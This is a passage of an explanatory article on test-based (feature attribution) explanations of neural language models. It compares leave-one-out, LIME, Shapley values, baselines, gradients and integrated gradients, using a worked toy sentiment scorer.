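# Test-based explanation of neural language models: which words of an input drive a prediction

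## What is a test-based explanation?

A test-based explanation shows which words or phrases in the input text contributed most to one prediction of a neural language model. For example, if a model labels a film review Negative, the explanation may mark the words "dull" and "far too long". The reader usually sees a highlight, which is the original text with the important words coloured in.

Such explanations exist because neural networks are hard to read directly. A person can follow the rule at each node of a decision tree, an older type of model, but the layers of a neural network hold only large tables of numbers. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024), a survey of over 110 explanation methods, gives several reasons for wanting explanations. They can expose accidental shortcuts in a dataset and help developers find and repair a model's weaknesses.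 They may also help people in fields such as health or law decide when to trust a prediction.

The term "test-based" comes from *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2021), a review of existing methods. Other researchers more often write of "feature attribution", "input attribution" or "saliency". *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) lists the same kind of explanation under "input features", and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis, uses the term "highlight explanations".

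### The basic terms

Developers first train a model on a large set of labeled examples, such as film reviews marked Positive or Negative. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions fit the labels reasonably well. The parameters usually then stay fixed, and the model receives new texts. The **test input** is the text whose prediction someone wants to explain. "Test" only means that the text arrives after training, so it can be a customer's email or an item from a benchmark.

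A model reads text in **tokens**. A token is a word or part of a word, depending on the model. The examples below treat every word as one token. A run of consecutive tokens, such as "far too long", is a **span**. Because a model can only calculate with numbers, it replaces each token with a list of numbers, the token's **embedding**. In the sentiment models trained in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2015), each word had an embedding of 60 numbers. The model's layers combine the embeddings of all the tokens and finally produce one number for each possible class.

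That final number is the logit of the class. The softmax function then converts the logits of all classes into probabilities that add up to 1. The **prediction score** is the number being explained, usually the logit or the logarithm of the probability. The choice can affect the result, because the probability of Positive rises when the logit of Positive rises, but also when the logit of Negative falls. Someone who wants to know what counts towards Positive alone will therefore prefer the logit. The target class also needs to be stated, as Nguyen (2026) stresses in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, because a word that counts towards one class may count against another.

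An explanation, in its most common form, is a list of **attribution scores**, one per token. Sun's thesis writes it as

a = (a₁, a₂, …, aₙ),

where n is the number of tokens and aᵢ is a real number that estimates how important token i was to the prediction. Many methods produce scores with a sign, so that a positive score means support for the class and a negative score means evidence against it. Others give only a size. The **highlight** is the visible version of this list, with the highest-scoring tokens marked.

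The list explains the prediction the model made, even if that prediction is wrong. Madsen and colleagues illustrate this with the review "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama". Its correct label is negative, but the model in their invented example gives that label a probability of only 0.18. A good explanation of this prediction would show which words led the model to the wrong answer.

### A running example

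The sentence "the movie is not fascinating" is the example throughout. It has five tokens, so an explanation of it has five attribution scores.

In place of a real network, the example uses a toy scorer whose workings are fully visible. Its score for the class Positive is

S = 2F − 3NF,

where F is 1 if the word "fascinating" is present and 0 if it is absent, and N is the same for "not". A score above 0 favours Positive and a score below 0 counts against it. All other words are ignored.

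| Text | F | N | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| the movie is not fascinating | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| fascinating | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| not | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (empty text) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The term 2F adds 2 to the score when the word "fascinating" is present. The term 3NF applies only when "not" and "fascinating" are both present, and subtracting it lowers the score from 2 to −1. The word "not" has no effect by itself, which is roughly how negation works in English, where "not" needs something to negate.

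Since "the", "movie" and "is" never change the score, their attribution scores should be 0. It is less obvious how to divide the −1 between "not" and "fascinating". Methods divide it differently, and the toy scorer lets us check each answer against a formula.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, also coded words as present or absent in LIME, a method that explains the predictions of any classifier. They reasoned that an explanation should use units that people understand, whatever the model itself uses. A reader can understand that a word was present but can't interpret the embedding of 60 numbers that the network receives.

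### The central idea

Sun and colleagues start from the intuition that some tokens or spans contribute more to a prediction than others, so the one that contributes most can usually explain the prediction. In their example, a model predicts Positive for "the movie is fascinating", and "fascinating" contributes most. If someone inserts "not" before it, the two-word span "not fascinating" contributes most.

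The first half of this intuition is hard to dispute, but the second needs more care because a list with one score per token suggests that each token contributes independently. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) describe the linearity assumption, which holds that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. They found that much of the work on heatmaps (coloured displays of attribution scores) relies on this assumption, but they did not endorse it. The toy scorer violates it because the effect of "not" depends entirely on whether "fascinating" is present. Attribution scores can still be useful, but a single number for "not" omits this dependence.

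The review by Sun and colleagues divides explanation methods according to where they look for the cause of a prediction:

- Training-based methods identify the training examples responsible for it, such as earlier reviews with similar wording.
- Test-based methods identify the responsible parts of the test input.
- Hybrid methods connect the two, and identify the training examples that made a particular part of the test input important.

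The review lists only one hybrid method, from *Pair the Dots* (2020). It first finds the salient part of the test input, then traces that part's importance back to the training data using influence functions, which estimate the effect of individual training examples.

### Post-hoc methods and methods trained with the model

Explanation methods also differ in timing. A post-hoc method explains a model that has already been trained. Other methods build the explanation into the model and train both together. Sun and colleagues call these methods "joint", Lyu and colleagues "built-in", and Madsen and colleagues "intrinsic".

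Test-based explanation includes both post-hoc and joint methods. Saliency methods are post-hoc because they calculate a score for each token from the finished network. Attention is a joint method in the 2021 classification because the attention weights, which set how much each token feeds into the next stage of the calculation, are part of the network and are learned in the same training. Models that generate an explanation along with their answer are also joint methods in this classification.

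Post-hoc methods leave the model unchanged, so they cannot lower its accuracy, and an investigator can apply them after something has gone wrong. Some need access only to inputs and outputs, while others need the network's internals. Critics prefer models that are interpretable by design, because a model that wasn't designed to be explained may not allow a true explanation, and post-hoc methods will then supply a false one. Jacovi and Goldberg reply that interpretability by design is only a claim until someone has verified it. They give the example of attention, which many researchers considered inherently interpretable before later experiments cast doubt on that.

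Any method that produces attribution scores for one test input gives a *local* explanation. The scores for "the movie is not fascinating" apply to that sentence and do not show how the model treats "not" in general.

### From images to text

The idea came to language processing from computer vision. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) ranked a photograph's pixels by their influence on the score a network gave to one of 1,000 classes. They measured how much the score would change if each pixel changed very slightly, and displayed the results as an image called a saliency map. They credited a 2010 paper by Baehrens and colleagues with a similar technique.

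The maps needed no extra training data, and they contained information about where the object was. When the team used them to draw boxes around objects in a public competition, the error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winning entry, which had learned from examples of correct boxes. In the same year, *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) described a different approach, which was to cover parts of an image and observe how the classifier's output changed.

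Both approaches soon had counterparts for text. In 2015, Li and colleagues applied the saliency calculation to word embeddings. For the sentence "I hate the movie", all three of their networks gave "hate" a high score. For "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", the simplest network correctly classified the sentence as very negative, but the heatmap emphasised only the second clause. The same network confidently classified "though the plot is interesting" on its own as positive, so its negative classification of the full sentence must have relied on the first clause, which the heatmap left almost blank. Li and colleagues took this as a limit of their method, which replaces a complicated function with a simple approximation.

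*Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) set out a general method of erasing words or phrases and recording the effect on the model's decision, the textual equivalent of covering part of an image. *Interpreting Neural Networks to Improve Politeness Comprehension* (2016) applied saliency to requests that Wikipedia editors had written to each other. In one request, the expected markers of politeness, "please" and "could you", received some weight, but "help" received much more. LIME (2016) used one procedure for both images and text.

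Sun and colleagues attribute the difficulty of this transfer to the discrete nature of language. A pixel can become slightly brighter and remain a valid pixel, whereas the word "not" has no slightly different version. A small change to its embedding is easy to calculate, but the result is generally not the embedding of any word, so it is unclear what text the changed input represents.

Removing a word causes a related problem. Ribeiro and colleagues could grey out a patch of an image to represent it as missing, but text has no obvious equivalent. A researcher can delete the word, replace it with a special mask token or set its embedding to zero. Each option is a different **baseline**, the reference input that stands for missing information. Word order adds to the difficulty, because sentences have more structure than arrangements of pixels, and words change each other's meaning, as "not"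 and "fascinating" do.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

A highlight can be judged by its faithfulness and its plausibility. Most later work uses Jacovi and Goldberg's definitions of these terms. **Faithfulness** is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, and **plausibility** is how convincing the explanation is to people.

An explanation can convince readers without being faithful. Suppose a second toy scorer gives −1 to every text that contains the word "movie" and ignores everything else. It gives −1 to "the movie is not fascinating", as the first scorer does. A highlight on "not fascinating" would convince most readers, because they would give the same reason themselves. The highlight is faithful for the first scorer but false for the second, and readers could not tell this from the sentence, the score or the highlight.

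An explanation can also look wrong and still be accurate. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a classifier (a support vector machine, not a neural network) that sorted messages from internet discussion groups into Christianity and Atheism. It was right on 94% of the messages held back for testing. For one message, LIME showed that the prediction rested on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection with either subject. This was still a credible description of the classifier, because "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to Atheism. The implausible words were useful because they revealed that the classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset.

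Confusing plausibility with faithfulness can do harm. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects how the model reached its result. In that situation, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind. Lyu and colleagues cite experiments in which a model relied on sensitive features such as race and gender, and an unfaithful explanation could hide this from users.

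Human approval cannot establish that a highlight is faithful, meaning that it matches the model's reasoning. If people could tell by looking, they would already understand the model and would not need the highlight. Researchers instead test faithfulness on the model itself, for instance by removing the highlighted words and measuring the change in the prediction score.

An explanation can also be useful, meaning that it helps people do what they set out to do. Sun's thesis calls this property utility. It does not guarantee faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when the highlights looked sensible, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked. Sun and colleagues claim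 that test-based explanations give useful information to people with no background in AI. This claim therefore needs evidence from such people, separate from any evidence that the scores are accurate.

No highlight is likely to be completely faithful, because a few marked words are much simpler than the calculation they summarise. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue for judging faithfulness by degree, for a particular model and task. In their example, a method might be faithful enough for the sentiment of film reviews but not for question answering.

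## What does removing a word reveal?

The most direct way to find out whether a word mattered is to take it out, run the model again and see how the prediction score changes. Sun and colleagues call such methods perturbation-based. An investigator only has to submit altered texts and read the results, and does not need to see the model's parameters or layers.

Many people can use a model only through an API, an online interface that accepts a text and returns the model's output. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) points out that proprietary APIs give no access to gradients or attention weights, the internal quantities that other attribution methods rely on. Perturbation methods still work without them.

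The best-known word-removal methods are leave-one-out, LIME and Shapley values. They can give the same word different scores, even scores with different signs, and the toy scorer is simple enough to show why.

### Leave-one-out

Leave-one-out removes each word in turn while all the others stay in place. The attribution score of word i is

aᵢ = S(x) − S(x without word i),

where x is the full text and S is the prediction score. If S falls when the word goes, the attribution score is positive.

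In the running example, the full sentence scores −1. Removing "not" leaves "the movie is fascinating", which scores 2, so "not" gets −1 − 2 = −3. Removing "fascinating" leaves "the movie is not", which scores 0, so "fascinating" gets −1 − 0 = −1. The other three words get 0.

These attribution scores add up to −4, although the sentence scores only −1. The totals differ because removing either word makes the term −3NF zero, so both words' scores include the full −3.

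*Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* applied leave-one-out to recurrent networks, an older type of language model, trained on film reviews. Each word's score was the relative change in the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability) of the correct label. A negative score means the word misled the model, which gives the correct label a higher probability without it. For example, "revelatory" scored −0.90 in the negative review "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", and "skip" scored −0.83 in the positive review "skip work to see it at the first opportunity".

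Leave-one-out can also miss words that matter. Suppose a scorer gives −1 to any review that contains "dull" or "boring", and a review contains both. Deleting either word alone leaves the score at −1, so both words get 0, even though they are the only words that affect the score. An investigator has to remove several words at once to detect this. The same 2016 work included a search for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the prediction.

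### LIME

LIME removes many different combinations of words and looks for a simple formula that fits the results. For text, the procedure of Ribeiro and colleagues has these steps:

1. Make an altered text by keeping a random selection of the words. The number of words to keep is also random.
2. Run the model on the altered text and record its score for the class.
3. Give the altered text a weight, which is larger the more it resembles the original.
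4. Repeat these steps, for example 5,000 times.
5. Fit a linear model to the recorded scores. A linear model starts from a fixed amount and adds a further amount for each word present. The further amounts are the attribution scores.

In symbols, the linear model is

g(z) = a₀ + a₁z₁ + … + aₙzₙ,

where zᵢ is 1 if the altered text z contains word i and 0 if it does not. LIME chooses the numbers a₀ to aₙ that minimise

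Σ π(z) · [S(z) − g(z)]², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).

Here D is the distance between the altered text and the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight π falls as the distance grows. The user also limits the number of words in the explanation to keep it short enough to read. The model only has to return a probability for the class, or even just its decision.

Only two words affect the toy scorer, so four versions of the sentence are enough to show how the fit works. The table gives the real scores and two fits. The unweighted fit counts all four versions equally. The weighted fit gives the full sentence weight 4, each version that lacks one of the two words weight 2, and the version that lacks both weight 1.

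| Words present | Real score | Unweighted fit | Weighted fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" and "fascinating" | −1 | −0.25 | −0.67 |
| "fascinating" only | 2 | 1.25 | 1.33 |
| "not" only | 0 | −0.75 | −0.67 |
| neither | 0 | 0.75 | 1.33 |

The unweighted fit gives −1.5 to "not" and +0.5 to "fascinating", with a starting amount of 0.75. It predicts −0.25 for the full sentence instead of −1, because no sum of separate word effects can reproduce all four scores.

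The weighted fit gives −2 to "not" and 0 to "fascinating". As the weight of the version that lacks both words shrinks towards zero, the scores approach −3 for "not" and −1 for "fascinating", the same as in leave-one-out. The score for "fascinating" can therefore be positive, zero or negative for the same model, depending on the user's choice of σ.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that a linear explanation may be unfaithful if the model is highly non-linear even for texts close to the original. They suggested measuring how closely the explanation matches the model on the altered texts and showing the result to the user.

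Deleting scattered words also disrupts word order, which matters to most neural networks. In *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) proposed a variant of LIME called LIMSSE, which uses 3,000 unbroken stretches of the text, each between one and six words long.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's earnings among its players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) made it a standard tool for explaining predictions, under the name SHAP. For a text, the words are the players and the prediction score is the total divided among them.

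The calculation starts from an empty text and adds the words one at a time, in some order. Each word gets the change in the score at the moment it arrives. That change depends on which words are already there, so the Shapley value is the average over all possible orders. The toy scorer ignores "the", "movie" and "is", which leaves two orders to compare:

| Order of arrival | Change from "not" | Change from "fascinating" |
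|---|---|---|
| "not" first | 0 | −1 |
| "fascinating" first | −3 | +2 |
| Average | −1.5 | +0.5 |

The averages add up to −1, which is the score of the full sentence minus the score of the empty text.

Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, give the general formula, which in the notation used here is

aᵢ = Σ [ |T|! · (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] · [ S(T with word i) − S(T) ].

The sum runs over every set T of words that does not include word i, and |T| is the number of words in T. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the words in which exactly the words in T come before word i.

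Lundberg and Lee also proved that a linear fit gives Shapley values if it uses the right weights. They called this version Kernel SHAP. An altered text that keeps k of the n words has the weight

(n − 1) / [C(n, k) · k · (n − k)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from n. In a five-word sentence, texts with one or four words have weight 1/5, and texts with two or three words have weight 1/15. Almost empty texts therefore count as much as almost complete ones, whereas in LIME they count least. The weight is infinite for the full text and the empty text, which forces the fit to match both exactly.

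In the toy example, the unweighted fit happens to give the same attribution scores as the Shapley calculation. The two can differ when three or more words interact jointly.

### Why "fascinating" changes sign

Leave-one-out gives "fascinating" −1, while its Shapley value is +0.5. Both calculations are correct, but they answer different questions.

Leave-one-out shows how deleting the word from this sentence would change the score. Because the sentence already contains "not", deleting "fascinating" raises the score from −1 to 0, so the word counts against Positive here.

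The Shapley value also includes texts without "not", where "fascinating" adds 2, so it averages +2 and −1 to give +0.5. The unweighted fit has a similar meaning, since across the four versions the score averages 0.5 when "fascinating" is present and 0 when it is absent.

A reader shown the evidence against Positive would see both "not" and "fascinating" highlighted under leave-one-out, but only "not" under Shapley values. Anyone who publishes such a highlight should therefore state which question it answers.

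### What to put in place of a removed word

All these methods need scores for incomplete texts, so the choice of baseline affects every one of them. The main options are:

- Delete the word and close the gap. This shortens the text and can leave an ungrammatical fragment such as "the movie is not".
- Put a mask token in its place, as Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, do. The other words keep their positions, but a model that rarely or never met mask tokens in training may react to the mask itself.
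- Set its embedding to zero. This also keeps the positions, but a list of zeros is generally not the embedding of any word.
- Try words that could plausibly stand there, and average the results.

For the toy scorer, deleting "not" and masking it have the same effect, because the scorer ignores every unfamiliar token. Plausible replacement gives a different result. Suppose a language model fills the gap in "the movie is ___ fascinating" with "not" 40% of the time, and otherwise with words that the scorer ignores, such as "truly". The average score is then 0.4 × (−1) + 0.6 × 2 = 0.8, so the leave-one-out score of "not" is −1 − 0.8 = −1.8, instead of −3.

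If p is the probability the language model assigns to "not", the attribution score is −3 × (1 − p). A word that the context makes almost certain therefore gets a score near 0, even if the prediction would change completely without it. The score is useful for measuring what information a word adds to the rest of the sentence, but it would mislead someone who wants to know which words the prediction depends on.

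Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, apply this kind of averaging to prompts. Their score for a prompt token is

A = log [ P(response | prompt) / Σ P(response | prompt with replacement v) · B(v) ],

where the sum covers every token v in the model's vocabulary, and B(v) is the probability of v given the rest of the prompt. The model itself supplies all these probabilities. A negative score means that the response would, on average, have been more likely with another token in that position. In the experiments, tokens with scores near 0 were mostly ones that the rest of the prompt made easy to guess. The exceptions came mainly from two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo.

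Lundberg and Lee's original definition of SHAP also relies on averaging. The score of an incomplete input is the model's expected output given the remaining features. Since this is hard to calculate, they allow an approximation that treats the features as independent. Applied to text, this approximation would fill the gap before "fascinating" without regard to the words around it.

Poerner and colleagues compared deletion with zero embeddings. In one test, they joined sentences from different Yelp reviews into a single document and checked whether the highest-scoring word came from a review of the class the model predicted. For an LSTM, a kind of recurrent network, deletion succeeded in 85% of cases and zero embeddings in 74%. In another test, the network had to predict whether the next verb was singular or plural, and a method succeeded if it gave the subject the highest score. When the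 prediction was correct, zero embeddings succeeded in 86% of cases and deletion in 79%.

Neither option was better in both tests, even for the same type of network. LIMSSE's results also depended on the task. It did best of all methods on the mixed reviews, but for another recurrent network, a GRU, it found the subject in only 62% of cases, compared with 81% for simple deletion. These networks predate today's large language models, so the percentages may not carry over. The results are still a reason to try more than one kind of removal before trusting a highlight.

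### The case for Shapley values and the objections

Lundberg and Lee support Shapley values with a uniqueness theorem. They consider all explanations that start from a fixed amount and add one score per feature, and show that only Shapley values have these properties:

- Local accuracy: the fixed amount and the attribution scores add up to the prediction score of the full input.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input gets a score of 0.
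- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever other features are present, its score does not fall.

Game theorists often start from a different list of properties. Naudot and colleagues use efficiency, which corresponds to local accuracy, symmetry, and the null player property. Symmetry means that two words with the same effect in every combination get the same score. The null player property means that a word with no effect in any combination gets 0, as "the" does in the toy example. The classical list also includes linearity, which concerns sums of games, but Naudot and colleagues leave it out because they never add games together.

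Leave-one-out also satisfies missingness, consistency, symmetry and the null player property. It fails only local accuracy, so the choice between leave-one-out and Shapley values depends largely on whether the scores need to add up.

Some applications need scores that divide the model's output among the words. *Shapley in Context* (2026) defends Shapley values for language models that read financial text, where the output can be a measure of risk that an analyst wants to divide among its sources. An editor deciding which word to delete doesn't need to divide a total and can use leave-one-out, which directly measures the effect of removing each word.

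*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that the uniqueness theorem for Shapley values applies only after someone has fixed the value function, the rule that assigns a score to each incomplete text. Deletion, masking and plausible replacement are different rules, and each leads to its own set of Shapley values. Two analysts using different rules could both calculate Shapley values correctly for the same prediction and publish different scores.

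Another objection is that the Shapley value averages over texts that can differ greatly from the input. Half of the Shapley value of "fascinating" comes from texts without "not", which mean the opposite of the original sentence. In a long review, most combinations of words are fragments unlike anything in the model's training data, and its scores for them may be poor evidence of how it processes real reviews.

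Scores that add up correctly for the full text do not necessarily describe the model's behaviour on other texts. Butler and colleagues measure this with R², which is 1 if an explanation perfectly predicts the model's scores for incomplete texts, and 0 if it does no better than guessing their average. For the four versions of the toy sentence, Shapley values have an R² of about 0.05, while the unweighted linear fit has 0.53. They also cite earlier experiments in which SHAP scored below 0. A low R² is a serious weakness if the explanation is meant to predict what the model will do when words are missing, but it matters less if the aim is to divide up one prediction score.

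### The cost in model calls

Every altered text requires another run of the model. The table shows how the number of runs grows for a single prediction.

| Method | n words | 5 words | 20 words | 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | n + 1 | 6 | 21 | 101 |
| LIME with 5,000 samples | 5,000 | at most 32 different texts | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Exact Shapley values | 2ⁿ | 32 | 1,048,576 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

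Exact Shapley values are impractical to compute for anything longer than a short sentence, so in practice people estimate them from a random sample of word orders. A hundred random orders of a 100-word text take about 10,000 runs. Another way to reduce the number of runs is to score larger units, such as sentences. A text of ten sentences has only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, but the scores then apply only to whole sentences.

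LIME can use the same number of samples for a longer text, but it then has more scores to estimate and estimates each one less precisely. As a rule of thumb, Butler and colleagues use between 2 and 8 times n · log₂ n altered texts, where n is the number of words. At the upper end, a 512-word review needs 36,864 model runs. Methods that also look for interactions between words can need more. One example is about 20,000 runs for only 100 words.

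The time per run also matters. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction by a random forest, a fairly small model, in under three seconds on a laptop, while explaining one by an image network took about ten minutes.

Averaging over plausible replacements takes even more computation. Taken literally, the formula of Shilpika and colleagues requires one model run for every token in the vocabulary at every position in the prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 100-token prompt would take five million runs. Their experiments used seven short prompts and models with fewer than two billion parameters.

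### When the model returns only text

The methods above need a number from the model, such as a probability. Shilpika and colleagues note that log-probabilities are easy to obtain from a model running on one's own computer, but not through a chatbot or a vendor's API. Chat models are also harder to test because their word choice is usually partly random, so the same prompt can produce different answers.

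Naudot and colleagues run the model on an incomplete prompt and score the answer by how similar its embedding is to that of the answer for the full prompt. Leave-one-out and Shapley values then use this similarity in place of the prediction score.

However, randomness in the model's answers undermines local accuracy. The Shapley calculation uses each incomplete prompt several times, and the scores add up to the exact total only if that prompt has the same value each time. Naudot and colleagues therefore store the first answer to each incomplete prompt and reuse it. This restores the exact total and reduces the number of calls to the model, but a second analysis may produce different scores because the stored answers are still random.

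The paper also proposes a sliding window to save more calls. The method calculates Shapley values for a few neighbouring words at a time, keeping all other words in place, and averages the results for each word. With a window of three words, a 100-word prompt needs at most 784 calls.

However, the scores no longer add up. With a window of two words, the toy example gives −2.25 to "not" and +0.5 to "fascinating", a total of −1.75 instead of −1. The word "not" falls into two windows because it is inside the sentence, while "fascinating" is at the end and falls into only one.

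Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, deal with the randomness by comparing groups of answers. Their method, Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis (DBSA), has these steps:

1. Collect a set of answers to the original prompt. Their sample code uses 40.
2. Replace one word with a near-synonym, which another language model can suggest, and collect a second set of answers.
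3. Convert all the answers into embeddings.
4. Calculate the average distance between answers from different sets, double it, and subtract the average distance within each set. The result is the energy distance, which is large when the two sets differ by more than their own internal variation.
5. Shuffle the answers between the sets many times, to estimate how often chance alone would produce a distance at least as large.
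6. Repeat for other near-synonyms and other words, and average the results for each word.

The analyst needs only the text of the answers and a separate model that produces embeddings, but the method requires many answers. With 40 answers per version, a prompt of 100 different words with three near-synonyms each requires 12,040 answers, even if the analyst reuses the original set for every comparison.

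DBSA also measures something different from removal. If a model treats "never" like "not", swapping them will barely change its answers, and "not" will get a score near 0. Deleting "not" could still reverse the answer. A low DBSA score therefore means that the exact word made little difference, but the answer may still have depended on having a word with that meaning.

Rauba and colleagues tried the method on a medical prompt about a patient with heart failure. None of the five highest-scoring words had a statistically significant effect, which they took as a sign that the model was stable. That is a reasonable conclusion about rewording, but a small sample of answers can also hide a real effect. They had no correct answers to check the scores against, and offered their examples as illustrations. When they compared models, the word rankings for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 correlated at only 0.14. The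 two models may depend on different words, but noise in the scores would also lower the correlation.

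## How are scores computed from gradients and layers?

An investigator who has a copy of the model can avoid most of the repeated runs that word removal requires, because a single calculation from the output back to the input can score every token. Gradient methods measure how steeply the prediction score changes as the embeddings change. Relevance methods divide the prediction score among the parts of the last layer, then divide each share among the parts of the layer before it, and so on back to the tokens.

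### The gradient of the prediction score

A gradient is a list of slopes. Each slope is the rate at which the prediction score changes when one number in the input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. A token with an embedding of 60 numbers therefore has a gradient of 60 slopes. Developers use gradients to train networks, so standard software can calculate them for all tokens with one forward and one backward run.

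A highlight needs one number per token. Sun and colleagues describe two ways to get it from the embedding e and its gradient g:

- The norm, √(g₁² + g₂² + …), measures the overall size of the slopes. It is never negative, so, as Madsen and colleagues note, it cannot separate words that support a class from words that count against it.
- The product with the embedding, e₁g₁ + e₂g₂ + …, usually goes by the name "gradient times input". It keeps its sign unless the analyst takes the absolute value, as the formula in the 2021 review does.

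The norm of the gradient shows how sensitive the score is to small changes in the embedding. The product of the gradient and the embedding estimates how far the score would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming the gradient stays constant. This estimate is exact for a linear model. Critics object that multiplying by the embedding may make the explanation less faithful, because the embedding is part of the input and not of the model.

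The toy scorer, S = 2F − 3NF, needs one small change before it has slopes. F and N must be able to take any value between 0 and 1, as if each word had an embedding of a single number. The slopes are then

∂S/∂N = −3F and ∂S/∂F = 2 − 3N.

In "the movie is not fascinating", both F and N are 1, so the slopes are −3 for "not" and −1 for "fascinating". The embeddings are also 1, so gradient times input gives −3 and −1. These scores match leave-one-out because the toy score changes linearly when only one word fades out. The norm gives 3 and 1.

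### When the slope is misleading

A slope describes the model at one point only. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows how this can mislead, using the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, which is called **saturation**. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so the gradient method gives x no credit, although x alone raised the output from 0 to 1.

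It also affects text, as with the "dull" or "boring" scorer from the discussion of leave-one-out, S = −min(1, D + B). If both words are present, D + B is 2 and the score has already reached its limit of −1, so both slopes are 0 and neither word is highlighted.

Probabilities saturate as well. In a model with two classes, the slope of the probability p with respect to the logit is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when p is 0.999, so the gradient of a very confident prediction is close to zero. Explaining the logit instead of the probability avoids this particular problem.

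Gradients in deep networks can also change abruptly between almost identical inputs, an effect called gradient shattering. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) give this as a reason for noisy attribution scores. But they observed the noise mainly in image models and saw none in language models, so shattering may not explain why gradients often do poorly on text.

### Integrated gradients

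Sundararajan and colleagues proposed to measure the slopes along a whole path instead of at one point. The path runs in a straight line from a baseline x′ to the real input x. For each number xᵢ in the input, the score is

aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα,

where α is the fraction of the path covered so far. A token's attribution score is the sum over all the numbers in its embedding.

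With the empty text as the baseline, both words of the toy example fade in together, so N = F = α.

| α | Score S | Slope for "not" | Slope for "fascinating" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 0.31 | −0.75 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | −0.19 | −2.25 | −0.25 |
| 1 | −1 | −3 | −1 |

The attribution scores are the average slopes along the path:

- "not": ∫₀¹ −3α dα = −1.5
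- "fascinating": ∫₀¹ (2 − 3α) dα = 2 − 1.5 = +0.5

Near the start of the path, "not" is too weak to have much effect, and "fascinating" raises the score. Once α passes 2/3, "fascinating" lowers it. Gradient times input uses only the last row of the table, so it misses the earlier rise.

The two scores again add up to −1, the change from the baseline to the full sentence. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property **completeness**, and it is the same as local accuracy. It always holds for integrated gradients, because adding up the small changes along a path gives the total change. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) explains that completeness is desirable because it ties the size and sign of a score to an actual change in the output. Integrated gradients also handles the saturated scorer. The slopes for "dull" and "boring" are both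 −1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so each word gets −0.5.

A computer approximates the integral with a sum over many steps. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed between 20 and 300 steps to come within 5% of the integral, and used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. They advise developers to check that the scores add up to the correct total and to use more steps if they don't. With 20 steps, their formula gives −1.575 and +0.425 in the toy example, a total of −1.15 instead of −1. It takes 60 steps to reduce the error to 5%.

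They also tried the method on a network that sorts questions by the type of answer required. Most of the highlighted words were sensible, such as "how many" for a numeric answer. But the network also treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question. This was an accidental pattern that a developer would want to know about.

### Do the axioms settle the choice?

Sundararajan and colleagues argued for their method from axioms, because they could not find an experiment that separated a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model or from side effects of altering the input. Apart from completeness, they require that:

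- if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the predictions differ, that feature gets a score other than 0;
- a feature with no effect gets 0, as with Shapley values;
- two networks with the same output for every input get the same attribution scores, however their layers are built (implementation invariance);
- the scores of a weighted sum of two networks are the weighted sum of their scores.

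Any method that adds up gradients along a single path meets these requirements. Only the straight path also guarantees equal scores for two features with the same role and the same values.

Averages over several paths can satisfy the same axioms as integrated gradients, so it is not the only acceptable method. Shapley values are one such average. The two methods agree in the toy example but disagree for the function min(x₁, x₂) with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁ because it is the smaller input along the whole path, while Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either result is "somewhat subjective". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* makes the more general point that every uniqueness proof for integrated gradients fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

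### Baselines and paths that are not text

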